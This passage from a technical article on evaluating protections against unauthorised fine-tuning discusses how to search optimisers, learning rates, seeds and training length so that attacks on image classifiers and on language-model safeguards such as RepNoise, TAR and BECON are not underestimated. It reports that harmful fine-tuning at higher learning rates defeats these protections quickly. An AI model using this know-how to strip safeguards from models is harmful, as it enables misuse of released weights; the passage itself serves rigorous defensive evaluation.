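NTLBench, the benchmark from Hong and colleagues, includes fifteen attacks on its five protections. Four fine-tune on labelled forbidden data, five fine-tune on permitted data, and six adapt the model using unlabelled forbidden images. The published attack results all come from CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with a VGG-13, 10% of the training data and up to 50 epochs. H-NTL and CUPI are further non-transferable learning methods. The table gives accuracy on the forbidden data.

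| Protection | At release (%) | Last layer only, better of two runs (%) | All layers, old last layer (%) | All layers, new last layer (%) | Best result without labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-transferable learning | 9.9 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| CUTI | 10.7 | 10.6 | 8.8 | 15.9 | 63.8 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 10.4 | 42.1 |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 24.5 | 72.9 | 68.5 | 56.7 |
| CUPI | 11.3 | 12.1 | 58.4 | 53.1 | 43.6 |

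Updating only the last layer (linear probing) had little effect on any of the five protections, so all of them would have passed a benchmark limited to that method. Full fine-tuning recovered substantial accuracy in most cases. Whether the tester kept the old last layer could also decide the result. H-NTL scored 53.3% with it and 10.4% without it.

Adaptation without labels raised the CUTI model to 63.8% accuracy, whereas the four labelled fine-tuning recipes reached at most 15.9%, which made CUTI look like the strongest protection against labelled fine-tuning. A fine-tuner who has labels can ignore them, so the best accuracy achievable with labels must be at least 63.8%. The four recipes therefore fell short of the true maximum by at least 47.9 points for CUTI and at least 15 points for non-transferable learning.

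Accuracy on the permitted data was another sign that the CUTI runs had gone wrong. It fell from 85.1% to 10.1% after all layers were fine-tuned with the old last layer in place, while accuracy on the forbidden data was 8.8%. The network could no longer classify either dataset, which looks more like a failed training run than resistance to a particular task. A tester who sees such a collapse should try a smaller learning rate before concluding that the protection worked.

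SOPHON did worst in the benchmark under labelled fine-tuning, although it was the only one of the five methods designed to resist that attack. The comparison is a little unfair, because the treatment had not worked well in this setting even before fine-tuning. It left forbidden accuracy at 24.8% and cut permitted accuracy from 88.2% to 69.5%. Hong and colleagues also give no from-scratch result, so the 72.9% after fine-tuning shows that the attack worked but not how much the released weights contributed.

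### Random seeds

The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images and the starting values of a new last layer. With Adagrad, the protected SOPHON model averaged 49.8% after 50 epochs, with a standard deviation of 32.4 points over five seeds. Two runs stuck at 10% and three at about 76% would give almost the same figures. In that case, no run would be close to the average, and an attacker would keep one of the successful runs.

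Deng and colleagues got a similar result when they raised the learning rate to 10⁻². After 20 epochs the protected model averaged 39.2% and the unprotected one 41.9%, each with a standard deviation above 30 points. With that much spread, some runs on the protected model must have scored far above 39%, and well above anything the smaller learning rates produced. They set this learning rate aside as too large for fine-tuning, which is reasonable if one looks at the averages.

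Language models show the same sensitivity. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise protection, reports that with one seed it withstood three epochs of harmful fine-tuning, while with another it failed after one epoch at the same learning rate. The main results used one standard seed. Even without a protection, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, in the most extreme case, across fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. If the difference between two protections is smaller than the spread between seeds, it is weak evidence that one is better.

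### A minimum search

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, ran into this problem earlier. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and the number of steps needed differ substantially between defences. The tester therefore has to search separately for each protected model. For an image classifier, a credible search would include at least the following:

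1. Update all the layers, once with a new last layer and, where the number of classes allows, once with the old one. Run linear probing as an extra check only.
2. Use SGD with momentum and at least one adaptive optimiser, such as Adam.
3. Try five learning rates for each optimiser, spaced by factors of about ten. If the best one is at the end of the range, extend the range.
4. Run each combination with at least three seeds. If two runs in five get stuck, a single seed misses the successful outcome 40% of the time, and three seeds miss it about 6% of the time.
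5. Choose the recipe by its accuracy on validation images taken from the fine-tuner's own data, then measure test accuracy. Picking the highest of many test scores would exaggerate the result.
6. Give the unprotected model and the from-scratch network the same search.

This comes to 60 runs for each released model and 30 for the from-scratch network, which has no old last layer to keep. Comparing one protected and one unprotected model therefore takes 150 runs for each dataset and sample size. That is feasible for a ResNet-18 and a few hundred images. For a larger model, the tester may have to shrink the search. In that case, the tester should list every recipe tried and report the best run as well as the average and spread.

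A smaller search can still support a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to well-defined threat models they have examined rigorously. For example, "near chance after 20 epochs of SGD with momentum" accurately describes the SOPHON model and gives an owner much more information than "robust to fine-tuning".

### When to stop training

Many tests stop after a fixed number of epochs, when the protected model may still be improving. Deng and colleagues also applied SOPHON to an image generator, with CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, as the forbidden data. The generator's error on faces was 0.892 after 5 epochs, 0.750 after 15 and 0.705 after 20. They stopped there and compared the result with 0.479 for training from scratch, although the error was still falling.

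*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that longer training also weakened the protections it tested on language models. In all 72 runs with a protection, the model ended more harmful than it began, although one protection kept harmfulness low on one model. O'Brien and colleagues ranked earlier studies by the longest attack each had tried, and found that step counts are hard to compare across studies because batch sizes, data and other settings also differ.

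The basic rule is to train until accuracy levels off. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting an attack's success against the number of steps to find where it levels off, then doubling the steps to check that success does not increase. When testing how much released weights help a fine-tuner, the tester can stop once doubling the training length raises the best validation accuracy by less than one percentage point.

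The learning-rate schedule can flatten the accuracy curve too early. The cosine schedule that Koh and colleagues used brings the rate close to zero by the last epoch, so accuracy would level off even if the network had more to learn. To double the training length, the tester has to restart training with the schedule stretched over twice as many steps.

A curve that is flat at chance needs a stricter rule than the doubling check. With Adam, the protected SOPHON model scored 9.8% after 5 epochs and 10.0% after 10, so it would have passed that check, but it then rose to 23.2% after 15 epochs and 50.2% after 20. The tester should treat a model at chance as one that has not started to learn, and keep training it. A sensible minimum is twenty times as long as the from-scratch network needs to level off, since SOPHON took about ten times as long. If accuracy is still at chance then, the tester can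 report that the model learned nothing within that number of steps, for the recipes tried.

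## Separating source knowledge from good performance

Piggyback accuracy may be high because the released weights contain features learned from the source data, but also because the piggyback task is easy, the permitted task taught the network something useful, or the weights are in a range that trains quickly. A single accuracy cannot distinguish these causes, so the tester has to compare the best results from several starting networks.

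### Four quantities

P is the protected model's piggyback accuracy, U is the unprotected model's, and S is the from-scratch baseline. B is the protected model's accuracy on the piggyback task before any fine-tuning.

| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Piggyback accuracy | P | Will the fine-tuner have a usable model? |
| Transfer gain | P − S | Did the released weights help? |
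| Retained share | (P − S) / (U − S) | How much of the help survived the protection? |
| Improvement during fine-tuning | P − B | How much did the model learn, whatever the cause? |

On any one dataset where the unprotected weights help, the first three quantities rank protections in the same order, because S and U are the same for all of them. The quantities differ when the tester compares datasets or asks how large an effect is. For example, gradient collision left similar piggyback accuracies on STL-10-10% (57.78%) and SVHN-1% (55.87%), but fine-tuning the protected weights beat training from scratch by 18 points on STL-10 and 33 points on SVHN.

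The improvement during fine-tuning is easy to misread because it depends on the starting accuracy. On CIFAR-100-10%, the unprotected model improved by 0.64 points, from 67.46% to 68.10%, while the gradient collision model improved by 41.16 points, from 2.41% to 43.57%. The protected model improved more only because it had more to relearn, not because its weights were more useful to a fine-tuner. On a new task, every network starts with an untrained last layer and about chance accuracy, so the improvement is just the piggyback accuracy minus a constant. The improvement is mainly useful for checking that a training run worked.

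Transfer gain comes closest to what researchers usually mean by transfer. Jiang and colleagues define transferability as the ability to gain knowledge from a source task and reuse it to lower the error on another task. Transfer gain measures how much the error fell, but not why, so a positive gain doesn't prove that the network reused source knowledge.

### Calculating the retained share

The retained share is

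R = (P − S) / (U − S).

For gradient collision on CIFAR-100-10%, with CIFAR-100 as the source and CIFAR-10-1% as the permitted task, this gives

R = (43.57 − 25.75) / (68.10 − 25.75) = 17.82 / 42.35 = 42%.

The table gives the shares for all four treatments, calculated from the accuracies in *Disposable Transfer Learning for Source Task Unlearning*. The figures in brackets replace the from-scratch network as S with the network trained only on the permitted task, whose piggyback accuracies were 27.67%, 41.90% and 31.33%.

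| Treatment | CIFAR-100-10% | STL-10-10% | SVHN-1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient collision | 42% (39%) | 71% (68%) | 85% (80%) |
| Random labels | 67% (65%) | 88% (87%) | 110% (113%) |
| Uniform output | 69% (68%) | 95% (95%) | 119% (125%) |
| Negative cross-entropy | 83% (82%) | 100% (100%) | 123% (130%) |

The from-scratch network is the right baseline for a claim about the fine-tuner, such as "the protected weights still give 85% of the original advantage over starting with nothing". The permitted-task network is better for a claim about source knowledge, because the owner never meant to remove what a network learns from the permitted task.

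The supplement also treats the permitted-task network as the better choice for comparing treatments because it performs poorly on the permitted task and has little knowledge of it. But this poor performance is a weakness, because a permitted-task network as accurate on CIFAR-10 as the released model would probably have a higher piggyback accuracy, which would further lower gradient collision's share.

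Rearranging the formula shows how the choice of baseline affects the result:

1 − R = (U − P) / (U − S).

The left side is the share of the help that the protection removed. S appears only in the denominator, so a higher baseline moves every share further from 100%, whether it is above or below. In these experiments the shift is at most seven percentage points. It could be much larger if the permitted and piggyback tasks were so similar that the permitted-task network did nearly as well as the unprotected model.

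The retained share is most useful for comparing experiments in which the weights gave different amounts of help. Gradient collision worked almost as well when the source dataset was TinyImageNet as when it was CIFAR-100, with retained shares of 47% and 42% on source data. It lowered piggyback accuracy on that data by only 12.7 points for TinyImageNet, compared with 24.5 for CIFAR-100, but the unprotected weights had also given less help (24.2 points, compared with 42.4). Across all three pairs of source and permitted task, the weights retained 42–47% of the gain on source data and 70–89% on new tasks after gradient collision.

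### When the ratio is unstable

Dividing by a small gain magnifies every error in the accuracies. If P, U and S each have an independent standard error σ, the standard error of the retained share is approximately

σ · √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²) / (U − S).

The square root is between 1.2 and 1.4 for any share from 0 to 100%. Koh and colleagues do not report the spread of their piggyback accuracies, but if σ is one percentage point, the 85% share on SVHN has a standard error of about 3 points. With an unprotected gain of 5 points instead of 39.57, the same share would have a standard error of 26 points, and the tester could not tell whether the protection had removed almost nothing or nearly half. To keep the error below 10 points, the unprotected gain should be at least about thirteen times σ. If it is smaller, the transfer gains in percentage points are more informative than their ratio.

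The ratio can also mislead when the unprotected weights are worse than random ones. In Zhai and colleagues' test of judging camera height, pre-training lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 57.8%. If a protected model scored 50% on that task, the formula would give a share of 137%, although the protection had made the weights even less useful.

When the denominator is well above zero, a negative share means the protected weights are worse than random ones. SOPHON's share after 20 epochs with Adam was (50.2 − 63.5) / (89.9 − 63.5), or −50%. A fine-tuner can avoid that disadvantage by overwriting the weights with random numbers and training from scratch, so the tester can report the negative figure but should treat the attacker's real share as zero. Readers can check for all of these problems if the report gives P, U and S next to every share.

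### Shares above 100%

The shares on SVHN-1% are above 100% because piggyback accuracy rose under the three rival treatments. With STL-10-10% as the permitted task, their shares on SVHN were again above 100%, between 117% and 125%. Their shares stayed below 100% on every other piggyback dataset.

These networks had clearly lost some of their source knowledge. In both experiments, their accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 7% or lower at release, compared with more than 65% for the unprotected models, and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100-10% recovered only 67–83% of the original gain. Yet they were better starting points than the unprotected models for reading house numbers (SVHN), where their retained share was above 100%. This could not happen if the retained share measured only source knowledge. Koh and colleagues interpret low piggyback accuracy as a sign that a model has unlearned its source knowledge,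 but the SVHN results show that piggyback accuracy on a new task also depends on other things.

One of them may be the state of the upper layers. Koh and colleagues concluded that the rival losses mostly damage the layers near the output, which are also the most specialised for the source classes. Losing that specialisation could help on an unrelated task. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (Mohamud and Brink, 2025) found that when two tasks have little in common, it is better to reuse only a network's lower layers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example from small language-model networks. Copying all the weights from one pre-trained network gave 18.8% accuracy on a recall task, while copying only its attention layers, which move information between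 positions in a sequence, gave 99.0%.

If this explanation is right, a fine-tuner could get the same benefit from the unprotected model by resetting its upper layers. The tester can try this by giving the last block of the unprotected ResNet-18 new random weights before fine-tuning the model on SVHN. If accuracy rises from 62% to about 70%, the fine-tuner could have achieved the same gain without the rival treatments. The original U was then too low because the search that produced it left out a useful recipe. If accuracy does not rise, the extra training during the disposal stage becomes a more likely cause.

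### A baseline that had barely started to learn

The from-scratch network scored 22.40% on SVHN-1%, which is hardly better than no learning at all. A program that always answered "1" would score within three points of that, because 1 is the most common digit in SVHN and makes up just under 20% of the test images. The short training run was probably the main obstacle, as the comparison with Zhai and colleagues' network suggested, so part of the transfer gain reflects faster optimisation and not source knowledge.

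The learning rate may also have worsened the from-scratch network's results. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned every network at an initial rate of 0.01. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared base rates of 0.1 and 0.02 on photographs, clip art and quick drawings. Networks with random weights did significantly better at the higher rate on all three, while pre-trained networks did better at the lower one. Using a single low rate for all networks therefore tends to favour the pre-trained weights.

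The retained share also depends on how well the from-scratch network is trained. If better training raised S to 50% and the other two accuracies stayed the same, gradient collision's share on SVHN would fall from 85% to 49%, and its transfer gain from 33.5 points to 5.9. This calculation shows how much a weak baseline can change the result, but 49% is not an estimate of the true share, because the other accuracies would probably rise too. Here, the weak baseline makes the released weights look more valuable and the protection less effective.

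### Reused features and well-scaled weights

Even with a well-trained baseline, a transfer gain can come from the size of the pre-trained weights instead of their pattern. If a network's starting weights are too small or too large, signals fade or grow as they pass through the layers, and training is slow. Pre-training leaves the weights at sizes that avoid this problem. To measure how much size contributes to the gain, researchers build a network with the sizes of the pre-trained weights but none of their features.

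In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) did this with a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. For each layer of a matched network, they drew random weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the pre-trained weights. They trained the networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Each score below is the percentage probability that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. The last column is the matched network's gain divided by the pre-trained network's.

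| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Matched random weights | Pre-trained weights | Share of gain from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 | −100% |

With 10,000 images, most of the small benefit came without any features. The ratio breaks down in the last row, where differences of a tenth of a point in opposite directions produce a share of −100%. The matched weights also sped up training considerably. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within the network, which preserves their exact distribution, gave about the same speed as drawing new ones.

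Raghu and colleagues also found that some useful features can be created without any training data. The first layer of a trained image network contains many Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. When they generated such filters from a formula and put them in the first layer, the network trained as well as one with a pre-trained first layer. An unauthorised fine-tuner could therefore get the benefit of these edge detectors without the owner's private images.

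These tasks were a poor match for ImageNet and had a lot of training data, so there was little benefit to explain. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with four architectures on five medical datasets, some much smaller. They tuned the learning rate separately for the ordinary random weights and averaged results over five runs. The table shows some of their results. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a design with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a ResNet. The metric varies by dataset, but a perfect score is always 1.

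| Network and task | Training images | Ordinary random | Matched random | Pre-trained | Share of gain from statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, eye disease | 3,662 | 0.684 | 0.721 | 0.894 | 18% |
| ResNet-50, eye disease | 3,662 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 | 7% |
| ResNet-50, mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 37% |
| ResNet-50, skin lesions | 25,333 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 | below zero |
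| ResNet-50, tumour tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 92% |
| DeiT-S, tumour tissue | 327,680 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.962 | below zero |

The image counts are for whole datasets, before the split into training, validation and test images. Where the gain was large, weight statistics explained little of it, and on skin lesions the matched weights did worse than ordinary random ones. For tumour tissue, weight statistics explained 92% of the gain, but that gain was only 0.012, and the pre-trained score had a standard deviation of 0.006. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that feature reuse matters in nearly all cases and that the earlier result applies to an unusual case, in which the dataset is large and very different from ImageNet.

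This makes it likely that reused features account for most of the gain on a small piggyback dataset that resembles the source, such as CIFAR-100-10%, but it is weaker evidence about SVHN-1%. Matsoukas and colleagues kept training until validation performance stopped improving, so a network that learned slowly had time to catch up. Koh and colleagues stopped after 30 epochs, so well-scaled weights were more likely to raise the final accuracy just by speeding up the early steps.

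### Shuffling the images instead

The tester can also keep the weights unchanged and destroy the features in the images. Neyshabur and colleagues cut each new task's images into square blocks and shuffled them. Large blocks leave parts of objects intact, while blocks of one pixel leave only the colours. The researchers then compared a pre-trained ResNet-50 with one trained from random weights, using 50,000 training images for each task. If the pre-trained model still does better on images with no shapes, that advantage can't come from features that detect shapes.

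On ordinary clip art, the pre-trained network reached 74.32% accuracy and the from-scratch network 57.91%, so about 22% of the pre-trained network's accuracy depended on its starting weights. This proportion shrank as the blocks got smaller, both on clip art and on photographs, as expected if most of the benefit came from reused features. On quick line drawings, which look least like ImageNet's photographs, the proportion did not shrink, so something other than visual features was helping there.

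Shuffling affected training speed differently from final accuracy. It drastically slowed the from-scratch network but barely slowed the pre-trained one. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that the benefit to speed does not depend on feature reuse. When they fine-tuned from earlier stages of pre-training, the speed advantage had nearly reached its maximum by epoch 10, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about epoch 60. A piggyback tester who uses a short fine-tuning run can therefore measure a substantial transfer gain on a task for which the released features are useless.

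### What later experiments add

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, removed source knowledge altogether by pre-training on tasks with nothing to learn. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, trained a small image network to memorise them, then trained it on a second set of random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch of pre-training saved roughly one epoch of later training. Pre-training on images of random coloured pixels could save more than one later epoch per epoch of pre-training, but the benefit soon levelled off.

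Yu and Guth then looked for the cause by testing two parts of the network separately. During memorisation, the last layer's weights had grown to 23.7 times their original size, while those of the convolutional layers, which extract features, had grown by only 14%. When they kept only the pre-trained last layer, later training was still faster, but the advantage vanished once they scaled that layer's weights back to their original size. When they kept only the convolutional layers, scaling made almost no difference, so the benefit of those layers came from the pattern of their weights. They recommend that all future transfer experiments account for weight scale.

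The experiment used one small network and measured training speed, not test accuracy, but it suggests another possible cause of the shares above 100%. Koh and colleagues' random-labels treatment also makes a network memorise wrong answers for the source images, and this may have made its convolutional layers a better starting point. The enlarged last layer can't be the cause, because each piggyback task had its own classification layer. Memorisation also doesn't explain why uniform output and negative cross-entropy produced even higher shares.

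For transformers, the architecture behind language models, the evidence points more strongly to structure. Several groups have pre-trained small transformers on sequences generated by simple rules, such as nested brackets, before training them on another task. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the pre-trained weights within each layer and measured how much of the benefit remained, with 1 for the intact weights and 0 for random initialisation. This score is the same measure as the retained share. Shuffling badly damaged the benefit for recall and addition, but sorting and language modelling kept part of it. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy fell dramatically when they shuffled the weights of their best models. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested both shuffled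 weights and matched random ones. Both did significantly worse than the intact weights at following chains of linked items.

A random network matched to the released weights in mean and variance may still be an incomplete control. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) copied one property of pre-trained weights at a time onto random networks and measured how well the input could still be reconstructed from each layer. Some properties improved reconstruction and others worsened it, and no single property explained the difference between pre-trained and random networks across models. The paper measured reconstruction rather than fine-tuned accuracy, but its result is a reason not to attribute all of the released weights' advantage over a matched control to learned features.

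### Adding the controls to a piggyback test

Let M be the piggyback accuracy of a network whose random weights match the protected model's statistics layer by layer. The transfer gain then splits into two parts:

P − S = (M − S) + (P − M).

The first part is the effect of scale and the second is the effect of structure. The tester should build a separate matched network for the unprotected model, since a protection may change the scale as well as the features. All of these networks need the same fine-tuning budget and search. A practical set of controls for an image classifier would be:

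1. Draw matched random weights for each layer of the protected and unprotected models, and return the normalisation layers to their neutral settings, as Raghu and colleagues did. Fine-tune both networks on every piggyback dataset.
2. Fine-tune the protected, unprotected and from-scratch networks on a version of the piggyback dataset with shuffled pixels. A large gain there is a warning that the ordinary gain includes faster optimisation.
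3. Rescale each layer of the protected model to the size of the same layer in the unprotected model, then repeat the piggyback test.
4. Train another network of the same architecture on a public dataset about as large as the source data, adapt it to the permitted task and fine-tune it in the same way. If it does as well as the unprotected model, the gain does not depend on anything specific to the owner's private data.

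The third control is particularly relevant to gradient collision. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. Doubling all the weights in a convolutional layer therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but it halves that layer's gradients and so reduces the dot product of two such gradients to a quarter. In principle, a network could lower its gradient collision loss by enlarging its weights, without losing any source knowledge, and a fine-tuner could reverse this in seconds by shrinking them. Weight decay works against such growth, but Koh and colleagues do not report the sizes of their weights, so it is unclear whether any of the protection came from larger weights. If rescaling raised the model's piggyback accuracy, the original result would have overstated how much source knowledge the treatment had removed.

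Only the fourth control addresses source knowledge in the strict sense. P − M includes every useful pattern in the weights, whether it came from the private images, came from the permitted task, or is one that any collection of photographs would have taught, such as an edge detector. An owner who claims to have removed what the network learned from a particular dataset needs to distinguish between these, but one who wants to protect an investment may not care, since a free rider benefits from all of them.

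### When the level reached is what matters

If the feared task is harmful, the absolute accuracy matters more than any of these comparisons. A harmful classifier with a given accuracy does the same damage whether that accuracy came from private data or good optimisation. Koh and colleagues define piggyback accuracy as a measure of how susceptible a model is to unwanted tasks, and the cause is irrelevant for that purpose.

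Suppose a classifier for inferring people's sexual orientation becomes useful to an abuser at 80% accuracy. If S is 78%, U is 90% and P is 82%, the protection has removed two-thirds of the help, but the fine-tuner still has a working classifier. If S is 30%, U is 60% and P is 55%, the protection has removed only a sixth of the help, but nobody in the test has built a usable classifier. An owner who looked only at the retained share would wrongly worry more about the second case.

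Evaluators still need the from-scratch baseline to judge what the release contributes. If the search was thorough, a piggyback accuracy below the harmful level is reassuring whatever the baseline. If piggyback accuracy is above that level and from-scratch accuracy is below it, the fine-tuner reaches the harmful level only with the released weights, which is the strongest case for withholding or better protecting them. If both are above it, someone with the same data and budget could build the harmful model without the release, so better protection would prevent little.

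Small gains can matter too when accuracy is already high. In Yan's test with 5,000 images, the 2.2-point gain from the locked weights removed about 70% of the errors, which could make a system reliable enough to use unattended. Someone who understands the application therefore has to set the harmful level, and the tester should commit to it before seeing the results.

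## Measuring the whole curve and the cost

A piggyback accuracy is one point on a curve. A tester can fine-tune the released model on samples of several sizes and plot accuracy against the number of images, then draw a similar curve for training steps. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, describe reading such a curve either vertically, to find the performance at a fixed budget, or horizontally, to find the budget needed to reach a fixed performance, which is the cost to threshold.

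The two readings can rank protections differently, as in this invented example of piggyback accuracies (%):

| Starting network | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 15 | 40 | 70 |
| Protection A | 20 | 55 | 88 |
| Protection B | 45 | 65 | 78 |

With 1,000 images, A looks stronger because it limits the fine-tuner to 55% accuracy. But to reach 80%, the fine-tuner needs about 5,700 images with A (interpolated on a logarithmic scale) and more than 10,000 with B. The ranking by number of images needed also depends on the target accuracy. To reach 60%, the fine-tuner needs about 1,400 images with A and only about 560 with B.

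Learning curves also cross in real tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares its own protection, BECON, with TAR and RepNoise on the language model Llama-2-7B. The model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, and the table gives the percentage of its answers to malicious prompts that a moderation model then flagged as harmful.

| Protection | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 75 epochs | 100 epochs |
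|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON does best up to 10 epochs, but RepNoise takes longest to reach a score of 50. Among the fine-tuning lengths tested, TAR first passes that score at 10 epochs, BECON at 50 epochs and RepNoise at 75 epochs.

An attacker who can choose the learning rate needs less training than this. The five-epoch scores match those from a second test at a rate of 10⁻⁵, so the runs in the table almost certainly used that rate. In the second test, five epochs at higher rates raised the scores of TAR (at 5 × 10⁻⁵), RepNoise (at 10⁻⁴) and BECON (at 5 × 10⁻⁴) above 54. The amount of training measured with one recipe is therefore only an upper bound on what the attacker needs, and the tester needs to search for the recipe that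 requires the least training as carefully as for the most accurate one.

### The area between two learning curves

Ding and colleagues proposed a vertical measure that covers many sample sizes at once, the area under the sample-wise learning curve, or SLC-AUC. Despite the name, it is the area between two curves. If P(n) is the released model's piggyback accuracy with n images and S(n) is the from-scratch baseline, then

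SLC-AUC = ∫ [P(n) − S(n)] d(log n).

This adds up the transfer gain over all sample sizes. On average, a positive score means that the released weights helped, and a negative one means that random weights would have worked better. Because the data axis is logarithmic, the step from 100 to 1,000 images counts as much as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. In the invented example, with accuracies as fractions and logarithms to base 10, protection A scores 0.27 and B scores 0.44. A's lower score makes it the better protection by this measure, but the score doesn't show that B keeps the fine-tuner below 80% for longer.

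Ding and colleagues tested three protections on every pairing of five digit datasets, using a VGG-11 network. In their published scores, each row is a forbidden dataset and each column a permitted one. The layout is easy to misread, but only this reading fits their remark that CUTI is weakest when the forbidden data are USPS or MNIST-M (handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds). The table averages each row's scores over the four permitted datasets.

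| Forbidden dataset | Non-transferable learning | CUTI | Pruning | Pruning, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.41 | 0.87 | −0.55 | −1.02 to −0.07 |
| USPS | 0.47 | 1.98 | −1.02 | −1.56 to −0.47 |
| MNIST-M | 1.31 | 1.28 | about 0 | −0.13 to 0.16 |
| SVHN | 1.47 | 0.99 | −0.29 | −0.64 to 0.50 |
| Synthetic digits | 1.56 | 1.22 | −0.14 | −0.46 to 0.51 |

Non-transferable learning and CUTI had positive scores on all 20 pairs, so their weights still gave the fine-tuner an advantage over training from scratch. Pruning, the method Ding and colleagues propose, had negative scores on 16. Its clearest failures were between SVHN and the synthetic digits, where it scored about 0.5 in both directions. They attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets, which both contain colour images of digits. Pruning did better on a ResNet-18, with 19 negative scores and one of 0.33, which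 came with synthetic digits as the permitted data and SVHN as the forbidden data. The paper's abstract gives an average of −0.54 for pruning, but the 20 VGG-11 scores average −0.40.

These results are good evidence that pruning hindered this fine-tuner more than the other two methods did. They don't show how much of the original help pruning removed, because the comparison leaves out the unprotected models. The fine-tuning recipe was also narrow. Each run lasted 30 epochs at a batch size of 256, so a fine-tuner with 500 images made only about 60 updates, and the logarithmic axis gives these short runs a lot of weight. Pruning can set up to 99% of a network's weights to zero, which may slow the start of training. A stronger test would train for longer on the small samples and include a recipe that replaces the zeros with small random numbers.

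### What an average hides

A score near zero can hide a large benefit. Suppose the protected weights beat random ones by 20 points with 100 images, tie with them at 1,000 and lose by 20 points at 10,000. The area is zero, yet someone with only 100 labelled images gets a much better model from the release. Someone with 10,000 ignores the released weights and trains from scratch, so the loss at that end gives no protection. The tester can correct for this by counting negative gains as zero before computing the area, which gives 0.10 here, and by publishing the two curves along with the score.

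The gain can turn negative at large sample sizes even without a protection. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pre-trained language models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them on Python code. Their smallest models, with around a million parameters, did worse than the same models trained from scratch when given more than about 100 million characters of Python. They call this ossification, and suggest that pre-training can give a small model a bad starting point that it struggles to recover from. They did not check whether better training settings would fix it. A tester who finds a negative area should therefore also plot the unprotected model's curve before attributing the result to the protection.

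The score also depends on where the data axis starts and stops. Dividing the area by the length of the axis gives an average gain, which is 13 points for protection A and 22 for B in the invented example. That average still depends on the range. Extending the axis to very large samples, where the curves converge, lowers the average because the axis gets longer while the area barely grows.

Whitney and colleagues give a real example of how much the range matters. They trained small classifiers to read MNIST digits from three kinds of frozen features and measured the prediction error, or loss, on separate images. One kind of features came from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress MNIST images and reconstruct them.

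| Features | Loss with 60 images | Loss with 31,936 images | Images needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder's features were the best with 60 images and the worst with 31,936. Judged by the area under the loss curve, the autoencoder was also best when the curve stopped at 60 images, but the CIFAR-10 network was best when the curve ran to 31,936.

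### Data saved

The last column of the table is a horizontal reading. Whitney and colleagues define it as the smallest number of examples n at which the expected loss falls to a chosen level ε:

cost(ε) = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

The tester can use accuracy instead of loss. If performance improves steadily with more data, they don't have to try every sample size. They can find one size that misses the threshold and one that reaches it, test a size in between, and keep halving the interval that contains the crossing. If the model never reaches the threshold, the result is a lower bound such as "more than 31,936 images". With only 60 images, all three kinds of features would have scored "more than 60", which correctly shows that there was too little data to choose between them, whereas comparing their accuracy at that one size would still have produced a winner.

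Hernandez and colleagues measure the horizontal distance between the fine-tuned and from-scratch curves. The *effective data transferred*, D_T, is the additional data a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the fine-tuned model's loss. When fine-tuning data were scarce, their results fitted a power law:

D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding vocabulary and position embeddings. For models pretrained on text and fine-tuned on Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

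Take a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 142 million characters,

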